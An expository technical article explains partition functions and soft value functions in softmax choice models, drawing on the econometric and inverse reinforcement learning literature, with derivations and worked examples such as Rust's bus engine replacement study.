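# Partition functions and soft value functions in softmax decision models, and their use in inverse reinforcement learning

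## Sequential choices, softmax behaviour and the problem of inferring rewards

A softmax decision model describes a person, animal or machine that takes each available action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the probabilities add up to one. That sum is the partition function, a name borrowed from statistical physics. Its logarithm, multiplied by a number that sets how random the choices are, is the soft value function, which measures the value of facing the choice. Economists and machine learning researchers use both quantities to predict behaviour from preferences. They also use them to infer preferences from observed behaviour, which machine learning researchers call inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

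### Markov decision processes and hard values

Nearly all of this work uses the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of sequential decisions that affect what comes next. At each step the process is in some state s, and the decision maker takes an action a. The action brings an immediate reward r(s,a), and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). These probabilities, called the dynamics, depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there, which is what "Markov" means. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

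*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) is a good and historically important example. It models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. The state is a bus's mileage since its last engine replacement. Each month Zurcher can keep the engine or replace it. Keeping it incurs running costs that grow with mileage and risks a breakdown. Replacing it costs about $8,000 on average and resets the mileage to zero. Costs enter the model as negative rewards.

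A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Econometricians call these conditional choice probabilities. The policy and dynamics together determine the probability of any trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. This probability is the product of the probability of the starting state and the probabilities of every action and transition along the way (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

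The ordinary, or "hard", value of a state is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can collect from there. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′) ]

V⋆ appears on both sides of the equation, but for γ below 1 there is exactly one solution. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain why in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the econometric and machine learning work. If any two guesses for V⋆ are put into the right-hand side, the distance between the results is at most γ times the distance between the guesses. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess therefore converges to the solution.

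The expression in square brackets is the hard action value Q⋆(s,a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. An optimal policy takes the action with the largest Q⋆. Unless two actions tie for the largest value, that policy is deterministic, with probability 1 on one action and 0 on the others.

### Why optimal policies fail on real data, and the softmax repair

Those zeros make the model fail when it is fitted to real choices. Rust's records cover 162 buses over roughly ten years, including a group of 37 GMC buses of the 1975 model. Zurcher replaced 33 engines in that group, the earliest at 121,300 miles and the latest at 387,300, while five buses of the same model had passed 310,000 miles with no replacement. Suppose that only mileage matters and that costs rise with it. The optimal rule is then to replace an engine once it reaches a threshold mileage.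 The replacement at 121,300 miles means the threshold can be no higher than that, but the five unreplaced engines mean it must be above 310,000.

No threshold does both, so each one gives probability zero to at least one observed action. The usual measure of fit is the likelihood, the product of the probabilities that a model assigns to the actions people actually took, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Every threshold therefore has a likelihood of zero, however closely it matches the rest of the data, and the likelihood cannot be used to rank a sensible guess about Zurcher's costs above an absurd one. Rawat and Rust call this statistical degeneracy.

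The softmax rule removes the zeros:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s,a′)/τ)

Here Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s, and τ > 0 is the temperature. The denominator, Z(s), is the partition function of the state. If one route has value 3 for a commuter and another has value 1, the commuter takes the better route with probability 0.88 at τ = 1. The probability rises above 0.999 at τ = 0.25 and falls to 0.55, close to random choice, at τ = 10. As τ falls to zero, the rule approaches the optimal deterministic policy.

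A cruder fix is to keep the optimal policy but have the decision maker choose an action at random with some small fixed probability. This also removes the zero probabilities, but it makes a ruinous mistake as likely as a trivial one. Under softmax, the odds between two actions depend on their values only through the difference between them, and worse mistakes are less likely. Adding the same amount to every action's value in a state therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because values enter only after division by τ, one can always choose units of reward in which the temperature is 1.

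The two fields interpret the source of the randomness differently. In the econometric account, the decision maker's choices only look random to the observer. Zurcher sees things about an engine that the mileage record leaves out, and these add a payoff to each action that the observer can't see. If the hidden payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values), the choice probabilities are exactly softmax from the observer's point of view. In the machine learning account, the decision maker maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising. Gleave and Toyer value the bonus because it lets a model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that any set of demonstrations has some positive probability. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anybody should care how random their own policy is. Both accounts yield the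 same formula, so nobody can tell from a record of states and actions which one is correct.

The formula also doesn't specify which action values to use. One option is the hard values Q⋆, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tested such a model against their own in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The model is odd because Q⋆ assumes optimal choices from the next step on, so the chooser can err now but expects never to err again. The soft action value, written Q without the star, instead assumes that later choices follow the same softmax rule.

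### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to compute action values, and from them the policy, given the reward, the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature. The inverse problem, as *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2023) formally states it, is to infer a reward function from a policy computed from that reward. In practice the observer seldom has the policy itself and must estimate it from a finite record of choices.

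Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, a practice called revealed preference. According to AIhub, IRL differs in that it looks at many decisions in a row, while work on eliciting preferences typically looks at single ones. The sequence makes the inference harder. A shopper's choice between two apples directly reflects how much the shopper likes each. But when Zurcher keeps an old engine, his choice reflects both this month's costs and everything he expects to follow, and the observer has to separate the two.

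The reward may not be the only unknown, since a decision maker's beliefs about the dynamics may differ from the real dynamics. Rawat and Rust point out that when the reward is clear, as in a game that one either wins or loses, choices can help identify what the player believes about the effects of each action. In a footnote, Rust described his paper as solving an "inverse" problem in which both the reward and the dynamics were unknown. Operations researchers assumed an objective and a process of wear and derived the best replacement strategy, while he inferred the objective and the process of wear from the replacements.

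Copying people's behaviour is enough as long as circumstances stay the same. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour doesn't show what people would do under a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues, in 2022, estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict what would happen at other rates. The survey's machine learning example is a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

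The researchers who introduced the inverse problem to machine learning saw at once that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action in every state optimal. The softmax model avoids this problem because, even with all rewards at zero, it predicts specific probabilities (equal ones for a single decision) that data can contradict. Other ambiguities remain, and some of them matter a good deal for predictions about new circumstances.

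### Origins

The softmax formula was used in physics before it was used to model choice. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann used it for the probability that a physical system is in a given state, which falls exponentially with the state's energy divided by temperature. Josiah Willard Gibbs's 1902 textbook made it standard. In choice models, an action's value takes the place of energy, with the sign reversed. The terms "partition function" and "temperature" come from physics.

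Economists call this rule multinomial logit. Daniel McFadden developed it for one-off choices among a few alternatives, first in a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Rust's 1987 bus study extended it to decisions with consequences in later periods, which opened the field of dynamic discrete choice. To estimate the cost parameters, Rust starts with a set of values, solves Zurcher's whole planning problem for them, computes the likelihood of the recorded replacements, and repeats with better values.

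Machine learning researchers came to the question separately. Control theorists had already asked which cost function would make a given controller optimal, a problem that goes back at least to Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964. Ng and Russell (2000) posed it for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and did not use a softmax model. Many rewards fit such behaviour, so they proposed heuristics that favour a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

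Real demonstrators are rarely optimal, and Ziebart and colleagues addressed this problem in 2008. Their data were GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They gave every route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, with a partition function that sums over whole routes. Their method was exact for a road network, where each turn always leads to the same place, but approximate where chance affects the next state. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, handled chance properly and derived a recursion for soft values. They noted that replacing the smooth maximum in this recursion with an ordinary one gives the standard algorithm for computing hard values. According to Rawat and Rust, the soft Bellman equation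 now common in machine learning is identical to one Rust derived in 1988.

The two literatures still use different words for the same concepts, and "softmax" has two meanings. It usually means the rule for choice probabilities, but in the 2010 paper it means the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a single number that behaves like a smoothed maximum. Calling the second one log-sum-exp avoids the confusion.

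### A two-state example

A decision process with two states, A and B, is enough to show how partition functions and soft values work. The process starts in A.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | 1 | the process ends |
| A | continue | 0 | state B |
| B | high | 1 | the process ends |
| B | low | 0 | the process ends |

Transitions are deterministic, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the temperature is 1. The three possible trajectories are to stop at once (total reward 1), continue and take the high reward (total reward 1), or continue and take the low reward (total reward 0).

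In state A, the two hard action values tie, because stopping brings 1 and continuing also brings 1 if the chooser then picks the best action. A softmax chooser sometimes picks "low" in B, which seems to count against continuing. But continuing also gives the chooser a further choice, and whether it leans towards B depends on how much that choice is worth. In the inverse problem, an observer has the same table, but with a record of how often the decision maker took each action in place of the reward column.

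## The partition function of a single choice and why its logarithm is a value

In state B of the two-state example, the chooser picks between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, and the process ends. Nothing follows the decision, so the action values are just the rewards, and the state can drop out of the notation. For a choice among actions with values Q(a), the partition function and the soft value are

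Z = Σₐ exp(Q(a)/τ)

V = τ log Z

where log is the natural logarithm. At τ = 1, state B has Z = e + 1 = 3.718 and V = 1.313. The chooser takes the high reward with probability e/3.718 = 0.731.

The softmax rule takes a compact form in terms of V:

π(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/τ)

So V is the amount to subtract from every action value to make the probabilities add up to one. That alone makes it only a normalizing term. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) defines a partition function for any model in which an outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of a score. In many such models, the partition function is a sum too large to compute, and no one interprets its logarithm as a value. With a handful of actions the sum is easy to compute, but it is still unclear why its logarithm should measure what a choice is worth, especially when that logarithm, 1.313,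 is more than either available reward.

### A bonus for randomness

Suppose that the chooser can adopt any policy q, and that it receives the expected value of its action plus τ times the entropy of the policy. Entropy, −Σ q(a) log q(a), measures how unpredictable the action is. It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum, log n, for one that picks evenly among n actions. The chooser maximises

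F(q) = Σₐ q(a) Q(a) − τ Σₐ q(a) log q(a)

over all sets of probabilities that add up to one. econirl's *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence*, part of the documentation for a software package, gives the solution for τ = 1. For any temperature, a Lagrange multiplier η takes care of the constraint, and setting the derivative with respect to q(a) to zero gives

Q(a) − τ log q(a) − τ − η = 0

Only Q(a) and q(a) differ between actions, so q(a) must be proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), which is the softmax rule. We can rewrite this rule as −τ log π(a) = V − Q(a). Averaging both sides over actions drawn from π shows that the entropy bonus equals V minus the expected Q(a). The chooser's total, the expected Q(a) plus the entropy bonus, is therefore exactly V. In state B, the expected reward is 0.731 and the entropy is 0.582, so the total is 1.313.

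The same substitution shows what any other policy gets:

F(q) = V − τ Σₐ q(a) log(q(a)/π(a))

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from π, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when q and π are identical, so the softmax policy is the only optimal policy. Always taking the high reward in state B earns a reward of 1 and no bonus, 0.313 less than the maximum.

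Dai and Du derive the exponential form from a related problem, finding the most random distribution whose averages match given numbers. For a single choice, this means that no policy with the same expected value as softmax has more entropy. The result depends on measuring randomness with Shannon's entropy, the formula above. They show that other measures lead to other families of distributions, including some that give particular outcomes zero probability.

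### Payoffs the observer can't see

In the econometric account, the chooser takes the action with the largest Q(a) + ε(a) and receives no bonus. The ε(a) are hidden payoffs, called shocks, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, so each falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x/τ)).

The best payoff is below x only if every payoff is below x. Because the shocks are independent, the probabilities multiply:

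Pr(best payoff ≤ x) = Πₐ exp(−exp(−(x − Q(a))/τ)) = exp(−Z exp(−x/τ)) = exp(−exp(−(x − V)/τ))

The last step uses Z = exp(V/τ) and gives the Gumbel distribution of a single shock, shifted up by V. So the best of several payoffs with Gumbel shocks has the same distribution as a single shock plus the soft value.

A Gumbel draw with scale τ has a mean of about 0.577τ, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. The expected best payoff is therefore V + 0.577τ, or 1.890 in state B. Rawat and Rust use the convention of subtracting 0.577τ from every shock, which gives the shocks a mean of zero and makes the expected best payoff exactly V. The subtraction affects all actions equally, so it doesn't change any choice. But researchers who use different conventions will report different values for the same behaviour, and the gap grows when decisions follow one another. According to econirl, the gap is γμ/(1 −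 γ) for action values in an endless sequence of choices, where μ is the mean of the shocks.

The choice probabilities come from a similar calculation. Action a wins with payoff x if it pays x and every other action pays less. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second gives

exp((Q(a) − V)/τ) × (the density of the best payoff at x)

Integrating over x leaves exp((Q(a) − V)/τ), the softmax probability of a. This probability doesn't depend on x, so the size of the best payoff is independent of which action gives it.

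With mean-zero shocks, the chooser's average total payoff is V whichever action it takes, so the shock, the hidden part of that payoff, must average V − Q(a), which equals −τ log π(a). In state B, a chooser who takes the high reward has an average shock of 0.313 on that action. One who takes the low reward has an average shock of 1.313, because the low reward is worth choosing only when its shock is large. Weighting these averages by the action probabilities gives 0.582, the entropy of the policy, so the entropy bonus in the first derivation is the average shock on the chosen action in the second.

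### The cost of finding out

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) derives softmax from a third starting point. The chooser has prior beliefs about the payoffs but doesn't know them. Before acting, it may investigate anything it likes, but its payoff falls by λ for each unit of uncertainty removed, measured by the entropy of its beliefs. Matějka and McKay motivate this penalty by imagining a chooser who asks yes-or-no questions, each of which lowers the payoff by a fixed amount, since the expected number of questions is proportional to the reduction in entropy.

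It would be wasteful to pay to tell apart two findings that lead to the same action. The chooser therefore needs at most one finding per action, and its whole strategy comes down to P(a|v), the probability of taking action a when the true payoffs are v. Let p₀(a) be the average of P(a|v) over the prior, which is how likely the action is before any investigation. For given payoffs, the chooser's payoff minus its information cost is

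Σₐ P(a|v) v(a) − λ Σₐ P(a|v) log(P(a|v)/p₀(a))

This is the entropy problem with one change: the chooser now pays for departing from p₀. The same steps as before give

P(a|v) = p₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ_b p₀(b) exp(v(b)/λ)

and a net payoff of λ log Σ_b p₀(b) exp(v(b)/λ), a log-sum with weights. The chooser sets the weights to make this quantity as large as possible on average over its prior.

When the options look alike beforehand, every weight is 1/n and the rule is ordinary softmax with λ as the temperature. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, the chooser has no idea which is which, and λ = 1. Guessing incurs no information penalty and brings 0.5 on average. Finding out for certain brings 1 but incurs a penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.693, which leaves 0.307. The best plan is to investigate just enough to be right with probability 0.731, which incurs a penalty of 0.111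 and leaves 0.620.

The probabilities match those in state B, but the value is lower than V by log 2. With n options that look alike, it is lower by λ log n. A chooser who gives up some payoff to get information can never end up with more than the best payoff, while the soft value exceeds the best payoff whenever there is more than one option.

If some options look better from the start, choices follow a softmax rule in which λ log p₀(a) is added to each payoff. An observer who infers payoffs from choice frequencies then recovers a mixture of an option's payoff and how good it looked beforehand. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) points out that some of the weights p₀(a) may be zero. The chooser then never takes those options, whatever their payoffs turn out to be, and the remaining options form what economists call a consideration set. Kristensen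 and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, extend the model to choosers who already know part of each payoff, such as a price. They find the zeros attractive for modelling markets where people never pick certain products, though the zeros also make the model harder to analyse and compute.

### Does anybody want entropy?

A choice between two buttons that both pay nothing has a soft value of log 2 = 0.693 at τ = 1. If the entropy bonus is taken literally, a person should be willing to pay 0.6 to press one of them at random. This implication underlies Rawat and Rust's objection that people care about what they get, and about their policy only as a means of getting it.

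Under the hidden-payoff interpretation, the person doesn't need to value randomness, because they always take the best option and never randomise. The 0.693 is the average advantage of choosing between two independent hidden payoffs instead of having only one. If the buttons have no hidden features, the right temperature for this person is zero and the bonus disappears.

That reply assumes that hidden payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, and Matějka and McKay observe that there is no clear economic or psychological reason why they should. Fosgerau and colleagues instead allow any smooth joint distribution of shocks that can take all values, including shocks that are correlated between options. They show that the expected best payoff is still the maximum, over policies, of expected value plus a measure of randomness, which they call a generalised entropy. This measure is still the average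 hidden payoff of the chosen option. Independent Gumbel shocks are the special case that gives Shannon's entropy and the formula τ log Z. So the interpretation of the bonus as an average hidden payoff is fairly robust, but the formula τ log Z depends on an assumption about how the hidden payoffs are distributed.

On the information-cost account, the chooser cares about the effort of investigating, and entropy matters only as a measure of that effort. The two worthless buttons then have a net value of zero, which is probably what most people would say. Rawat and Rust mention this account as an alternative but note that it covers only a single choice. In a sequence of choices the chooser keeps learning, so its beliefs would have to be part of the state, which would make the model much more complicated.

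The objection has less force for machines, because designers can put entropy in an algorithm's objective. Rawat and Rust describe how Haarnoja and colleagues did this in 2017 so that a learning algorithm would keep trying every action while it learned. For people, the two defences give the same choice probabilities when options look alike but different values for the buttons (0.693 or 0), so choice frequencies from a single menu can't show which value is right.

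### Bounds, limits and derivatives

Whatever its interpretation, V behaves like a smoothed maximum. Let M be the largest of the n action values. One term of Z equals exp(M/τ), and no term is larger, so Z lies between exp(M/τ) and n exp(M/τ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

M ≤ V ≤ M + τ log n

V equals the lower bound only if there is a single option, and the upper bound only if all options have the same value. As τ falls to zero the bounds close in on M, and the soft value becomes the hard one. As τ grows, V rises without limit, but V − τ log n approaches the plain average of the action values. The commuter with routes worth 3 and 1 illustrates both ends:

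| Temperature | Probability of the better route | V | V − τ log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9997 | 3.0001 | 2.827 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 3.127 | 2.434 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 8.981 | 2.050 |

The last column is the commuter's net payoff on the information-cost account, if the routes look alike beforehand. As the information cost rises, this payoff falls from nearly the best route's value towards the value of a blind guess. Over the same rows, V rises with temperature because larger hidden payoffs make having two routes more useful. A soft value is therefore hard to interpret without its temperature.

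The bounds also suggest a way to compute V without overflow. At τ = 1, a value of 800 is too large to exponentiate in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Subtracting M first avoids this, because V = M + τ log Σₐ exp((Q(a) − M)/τ) and no exponent in this sum is above zero.

Differentiating V with respect to one action value gives

∂V/∂Q(a) = τ × (1/Z) × exp(Q(a)/τ)/τ = π(a)

A small improvement to an option raises the value of the choice by the improvement times the probability of choosing that option. This makes sense if V is an expected payoff, because the chooser benefits only when it takes the improved option. Fosgerau and colleagues give the general result, the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem, which holds for all the shock distributions they consider. Some of these distributions give an expected best payoff other than τ log Z, but its derivatives are still the choice probabilities.

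A second round of differentiation, starting from π(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/τ), gives

∂²V/∂Q(a)∂Q(b) = (1/τ) [π(a) 1{a = b} − π(a) π(b)]

where 1{a = b} is 1 if a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise. The bracket is a covariance. Score each action 1 when the chooser takes it and 0 when it doesn't, and the bracket is the covariance between the scores of a and b. For a single action it is the variance π(a)(1 − π(a)), which is largest at a probability of one half. Choices therefore respond most to a change in value when the chooser is evenly torn, and hardly at all when one option is nearly certain. For two different actions the covariance is negative, because improving one takes probability from the other.

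Variances can't be negative, so V is convex, meaning it never curves downwards, whichever combination of action values changes. V changes linearly only when every action value shifts by the same amount, and it then shifts by that amount too.

Integrating the first derivative gives the change in value from observed choices. If two options are worth 0 and one of them rises to 1, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.731. Integrating that probability over the change gives 0.620, which equals the rise in V. This integral is the area under a demand curve, which economists usually use to measure consumer surplus. The transport laboratory at EPFL computes it for changes to many options by changing one option at a time. Most of the terms cancel, leaving the difference between two log-sums. The order of the changes doesn't matter because the second derivatives are symmetric.

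NYU Stern's *Multinomial Choice Models*, a set of teaching slides, converts the log-sum into money by dividing it by the value of an extra unit of income and adding an unknown constant. Because of that constant, the result can show how much a new bus line is worth to each traveller, but not the total worth of having transport.

### Duplicated options

Splitting an option into versions that differ only in irrelevant details raises V, although it should add no value. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the standard example, in which travellers choose between a car and a bus that take equally long, and care only about travel time. If both options have a value of 0 and τ = 1, then V = log 2 = 0.693, and half the travellers drive. If half the buses are then painted red and the other half blue, and the two colours are listed as separate options, V rises to log 3 = 1.099, and the softmax rule predicts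 that only a third of travellers drive. With enough colours, almost nobody would drive, and V would rise without limit.

The cause is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Under softmax those odds are exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/τ), which doesn't involve any third option. Before the blue bus appeared, equal numbers of travellers drove and took the red bus. Softmax keeps that ratio afterwards, so the blue bus must draw equally from both, although common sense suggests it should draw only from the red bus. The psychologist Duncan Luce adopted the property as an axiom in 1959 and showed that the softmax form follows from it. According to Matějka and McKay, the economist Gerard Debreu raised the duplication problem against it a year later. Because the axiom and the formula imply each other, adjusting the option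 values cannot fix a softmax model across all menus.

In the hidden-payoff account, V rises by 0.405 because the model mistakenly gives the blue bus its own independent shock, and three independent draws have a higher expected maximum than two. The buses differ only in paint, which doesn't affect comfort, punctuality or the distance to the stop. Whatever the observer fails to see about the red bus therefore applies equally to the blue one, so their shocks should be almost perfectly correlated. Some of the gain might be real if the blue bus ran on a different timetable. A modeller can make the same error by listing one action under two names, which raises V by up to τ log 2 without changing what the chooser can do.

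One remedy is to let the shocks of different options be correlated. Wise and Hausman (1978) propose such a model in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, where they call the independence property quite unrealistic in many situations. Probit models use normally distributed shocks. Rawat and Rust note that normal shocks give no simple formula for either the choice probabilities or the expected best payoff, so both need numerical approximation.

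The nested logit model keeps the formulas by sorting similar options into groups, or nests. For the car and the two buses it computes

V_bus = ρτ log Σ_b exp(Q(b)/(ρτ))

V = τ log [exp(Q(car)/τ) + exp(V_bus/τ)]

The first line is the soft value of choosing between the buses, at a lower temperature ρτ. The second line treats "bus" as a single option with that value. The SAS documentation page *Nested Logit* calls the log-sum of a nest its inclusive value and says that ρ should lie between 0 and 1 if the model is right. The textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* gives the shock distribution behind the formula, in which two shocks in the same nest have a correlation of 1 − ρ².

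At ρ = 1 the shocks are independent, and a third of travellers drive, as before. At ρ = 0.5 the correlation is 0.75, V falls to 0.881 and 41 per cent drive. As ρ approaches zero, V returns to 0.693 and the car's share returns to one half. The chooser receives the full entropy bonus for randomness between car and bus, but only ρ times the bonus for randomness between colours. Fosgerau and colleagues' generalised entropies include this weighted form.

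*Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis*, a guide to estimation software, explains that the independence property holds within each nest but not between options in different nests. The remedy depends on the grouping, because options in different nests still have uncorrelated shocks. A tram that resembles both a bus and a train would have to go in one nest or the other. EPFL's *Nested logit models* warns that the likelihood can have several peaks when one estimates all the parameters at once, so a search may stop at one that isn't the highest.

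With information costs, the modeller doesn't need to group duplicates. Matějka and McKay prove that a chooser who knows in advance that two options always have the same payoff treats them as one. The buses together keep the single bus's weight, perhaps a quarter each, and the car keeps its half. With every payoff at 0, the weighted log-sum is log(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 0, the same as before the painting.

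Similar but not identical options fall in between. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, a train has a certain value of 1/2, and each of two buses is equally likely to be fast (value 1) or slow (value 0). If the buses are always both fast or both slow, the chooser takes a bus half the time. If one is fast exactly when the other is slow, one bus is always better than the train, so the chooser never takes the train and spends all its effort on finding out which bus is fast.

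Because the weights depend on the menu, adding an option can make the chooser more likely to pick one of the existing options, which no random utility model allows, with or without nests. Suppose a safe option pays 1/2 and a risky one pays 1 in an unlikely state of the world and 0 otherwise. If that state is unlikely enough, investigating isn't worthwhile, and the chooser always plays safe. Now add a third option that brings a large gain in the likely state and an equally large loss in the unlikely one. Finding out which state holds becomes worthwhile, and a chooser who discovers the unlikely one will often take the risky option it used to ignore.

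## Soft values over many steps and the choice probabilities they imply

In state A of the two-state example, the chooser can take a reward of 1 and stop, or continue to B and choose again. The softmax rule applies in A just as it does to a single choice, provided that the value of continuing includes what the choice in B is worth. That worth is the soft value V(B). Doing the same in every state of a decision process gives the soft Bellman equations:

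Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

Both accounts of random choice lead to these equations. In one, the chooser maximises the expected discounted sum of its rewards and entropy bonuses. If it will behave optimally from the next state on, its problem in s is the single choice of the previous section, with Q(s,a) as the value of each action, and the best it can achieve is V(s). In the other, the chooser sees a new set of hidden payoffs, with mean zero, in each state. Before it sees them, the best payoff it can expect from the next state is V(s′), so V(s′) is again the amount to add to today's reward.

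### Why there is exactly one solution

If the process must end by a known step, one can solve the equations backwards from that step. The action values at the last step are the rewards, and they determine the soft values at that step, which in turn determine the action values one step earlier. A process that may go on forever has no last step to start from, but the equations still have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The proof is the same as for hard values, with one addition.

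If two guesses for V differ by at most d in any state, the action values they give in the first equation differ by at most γd, because averaging over next states can't widen the gap and the discount multiplies it by γ. Changing every action value by at most γd multiplies each term of Z by a factor between exp(−γd/τ) and exp(γd/τ), so Z changes by a factor in the same range and τ log Z changes by at most γd. One pass through both equations therefore reduces the largest gap between the guesses from d to at most γd.

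There can therefore be at most one solution. A pass leaves any solution unchanged, so the gap d between two solutions would have to be at most γd, which is possible only if d is zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives this proof and shows that after k passes the error is at most γᵏ times its initial size. Cutting the error by a factor of a thousand takes up to 66 passes at γ = 0.9 and up to 688 at γ = 0.99. Rawat and Rust describe a faster method for patient choosers, called soft policy iteration. It holds a policy fixed, solves linear equations to find that policy's total of rewards and bonuses, and then applies the softmax rule to the resulting action values to improve the policy. A few rounds are usually enough, but the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states.

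Without discounting, a solution may not exist. For example, suppose a traveller can go home for a reward of 0, or walk round the block clockwise or anticlockwise for a reward of −0.5 and then face the same three options again. At γ = 1 and τ = 1, the equations require Z = 1 + 2e^(−0.5) Z = 1 + 1.213 Z, which no positive number satisfies. Each lap has a reward of −0.5, but picking its direction at random adds a bonus of 0.693, so the traveller does best never to go home. If the reward for a lap is −1 instead, Z has the finite value 3.784. Ziebart and colleagues warn that the partition function can fail to converge in an endless process even when the reward of every state is negative.

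Discounting keeps the accumulated entropy bonus finite, though it can still be large. The soft value is never lower than the hard value, because the bonus is never negative. With n actions, the bonus is at most τ log n per step, so the soft value exceeds the hard value by at most τ log n/(1 − γ). For two actions at τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 69.3. Even a large bonus doesn't affect choice probabilities if it is the same for every current action, because it then cancels out of the softmax rule. It does affect them when one action leads to more future choice than another.

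### A log choice probability is an advantage

Taking logarithms of the softmax rule π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ) gives the identity on which most of the inverse methods rest:

τ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The right-hand side contains the difference between the value of one action and the value of the whole choice. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of difference an advantage. The best action has an advantage of zero under hard values, but under soft values every action has a negative advantage when more than one is available, because V is then larger than every Q.

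In the hidden-payoff account, the size of the advantage is how much the chooser expects to lose if it must commit to action a before seeing this step's hidden payoffs. It then expects Q(s,a) instead of V(s), so its loss, in units of reward, is V(s) − Q(s,a) = −τ log π(a|s). The loss is larger for actions the chooser would take less often. At τ = 1, it is 0.693 for an action the chooser would take half the time and 4.605 for one it would take once in a hundred times.

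Writing out Q(s,a) brings in the reward:

τ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

An observer who knows the policy and the dynamics can try to solve this equation for r, as a later section does. The equation holds for every action, including bad ones. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V⋆(s) equals the reward plus the discounted next value only when the action is optimal, and exceeds that sum for any other action.

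*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) also proves the converse: if a policy and a function V satisfy the identity for all states and actions, they are the softmax policy and the soft value function for that reward. Dividing the identity by τ, exponentiating it and summing over actions gives the soft Bellman equation for V, because the probabilities sum to one. That equation has only one solution.

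### The two-state example solved

The example ends after two steps at most, so working backwards from B is enough. At τ = 1 and γ = 1, V(B) = log(e + 1) = 1.313. Continuing from A brings no immediate reward, so its value is also 1.313, while stopping is worth 1. The partition function in A is

Z(A) = e¹ + exp(V(B)) = e + (e + 1) = 6.437

and V(A) = log 6.437 = 1.862.

| State | Action | Q | Probability | Log probability (Q − V) |
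|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | 1 | 0.422 | −0.862 |
| A | continue | 1.313 | 0.578 | −0.549 |
| B | high | 1 | 0.731 | −0.313 |
| B | low | 0 | 0.269 | −1.313 |

The chooser is more likely to continue than to stop, even though continuing can't earn more reward. Of the total value of 1.862, expected reward makes up 0.845, the entropy bonus in A 0.681, and the expected bonus in B 0.336. A chooser who cared only about reward could get 1 for certain, so this one gives up 0.155 of expected reward for the bonuses. In the hidden-payoff account, it gives up that reward for hidden payoffs worth more than 0.155.

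### Softmax over hard values

Some early work in inverse reinforcement learning used the softmax rule with hard action values instead. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir treated an expert's actions as evidence about an unknown reward. They started from a prior distribution over rewards and updated it with a likelihood proportional to exp(αQ⋆(s,a)) for each observed action, where α is an inverse temperature that represents confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

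In the two-state example, both actions in A have a hard value of 1, so this rule, which ignores the softmax choice still to come in B, gives continuing a probability of 0.5 at any temperature. One could also take that choice into account without the bonus, by valuing B at the reward a softmax chooser actually collects there. The three versions rank continuing differently:

| How the chooser in A values state B | Value of continuing | Probability of continuing |
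|---|---|---|
| Reward from the best action (hard) | 1 | 0.500 |
| Expected reward from a softmax choice, no bonus | 0.731 | 0.433 |
| Expected reward plus entropy bonus (soft) | 1.313 | 0.578 |

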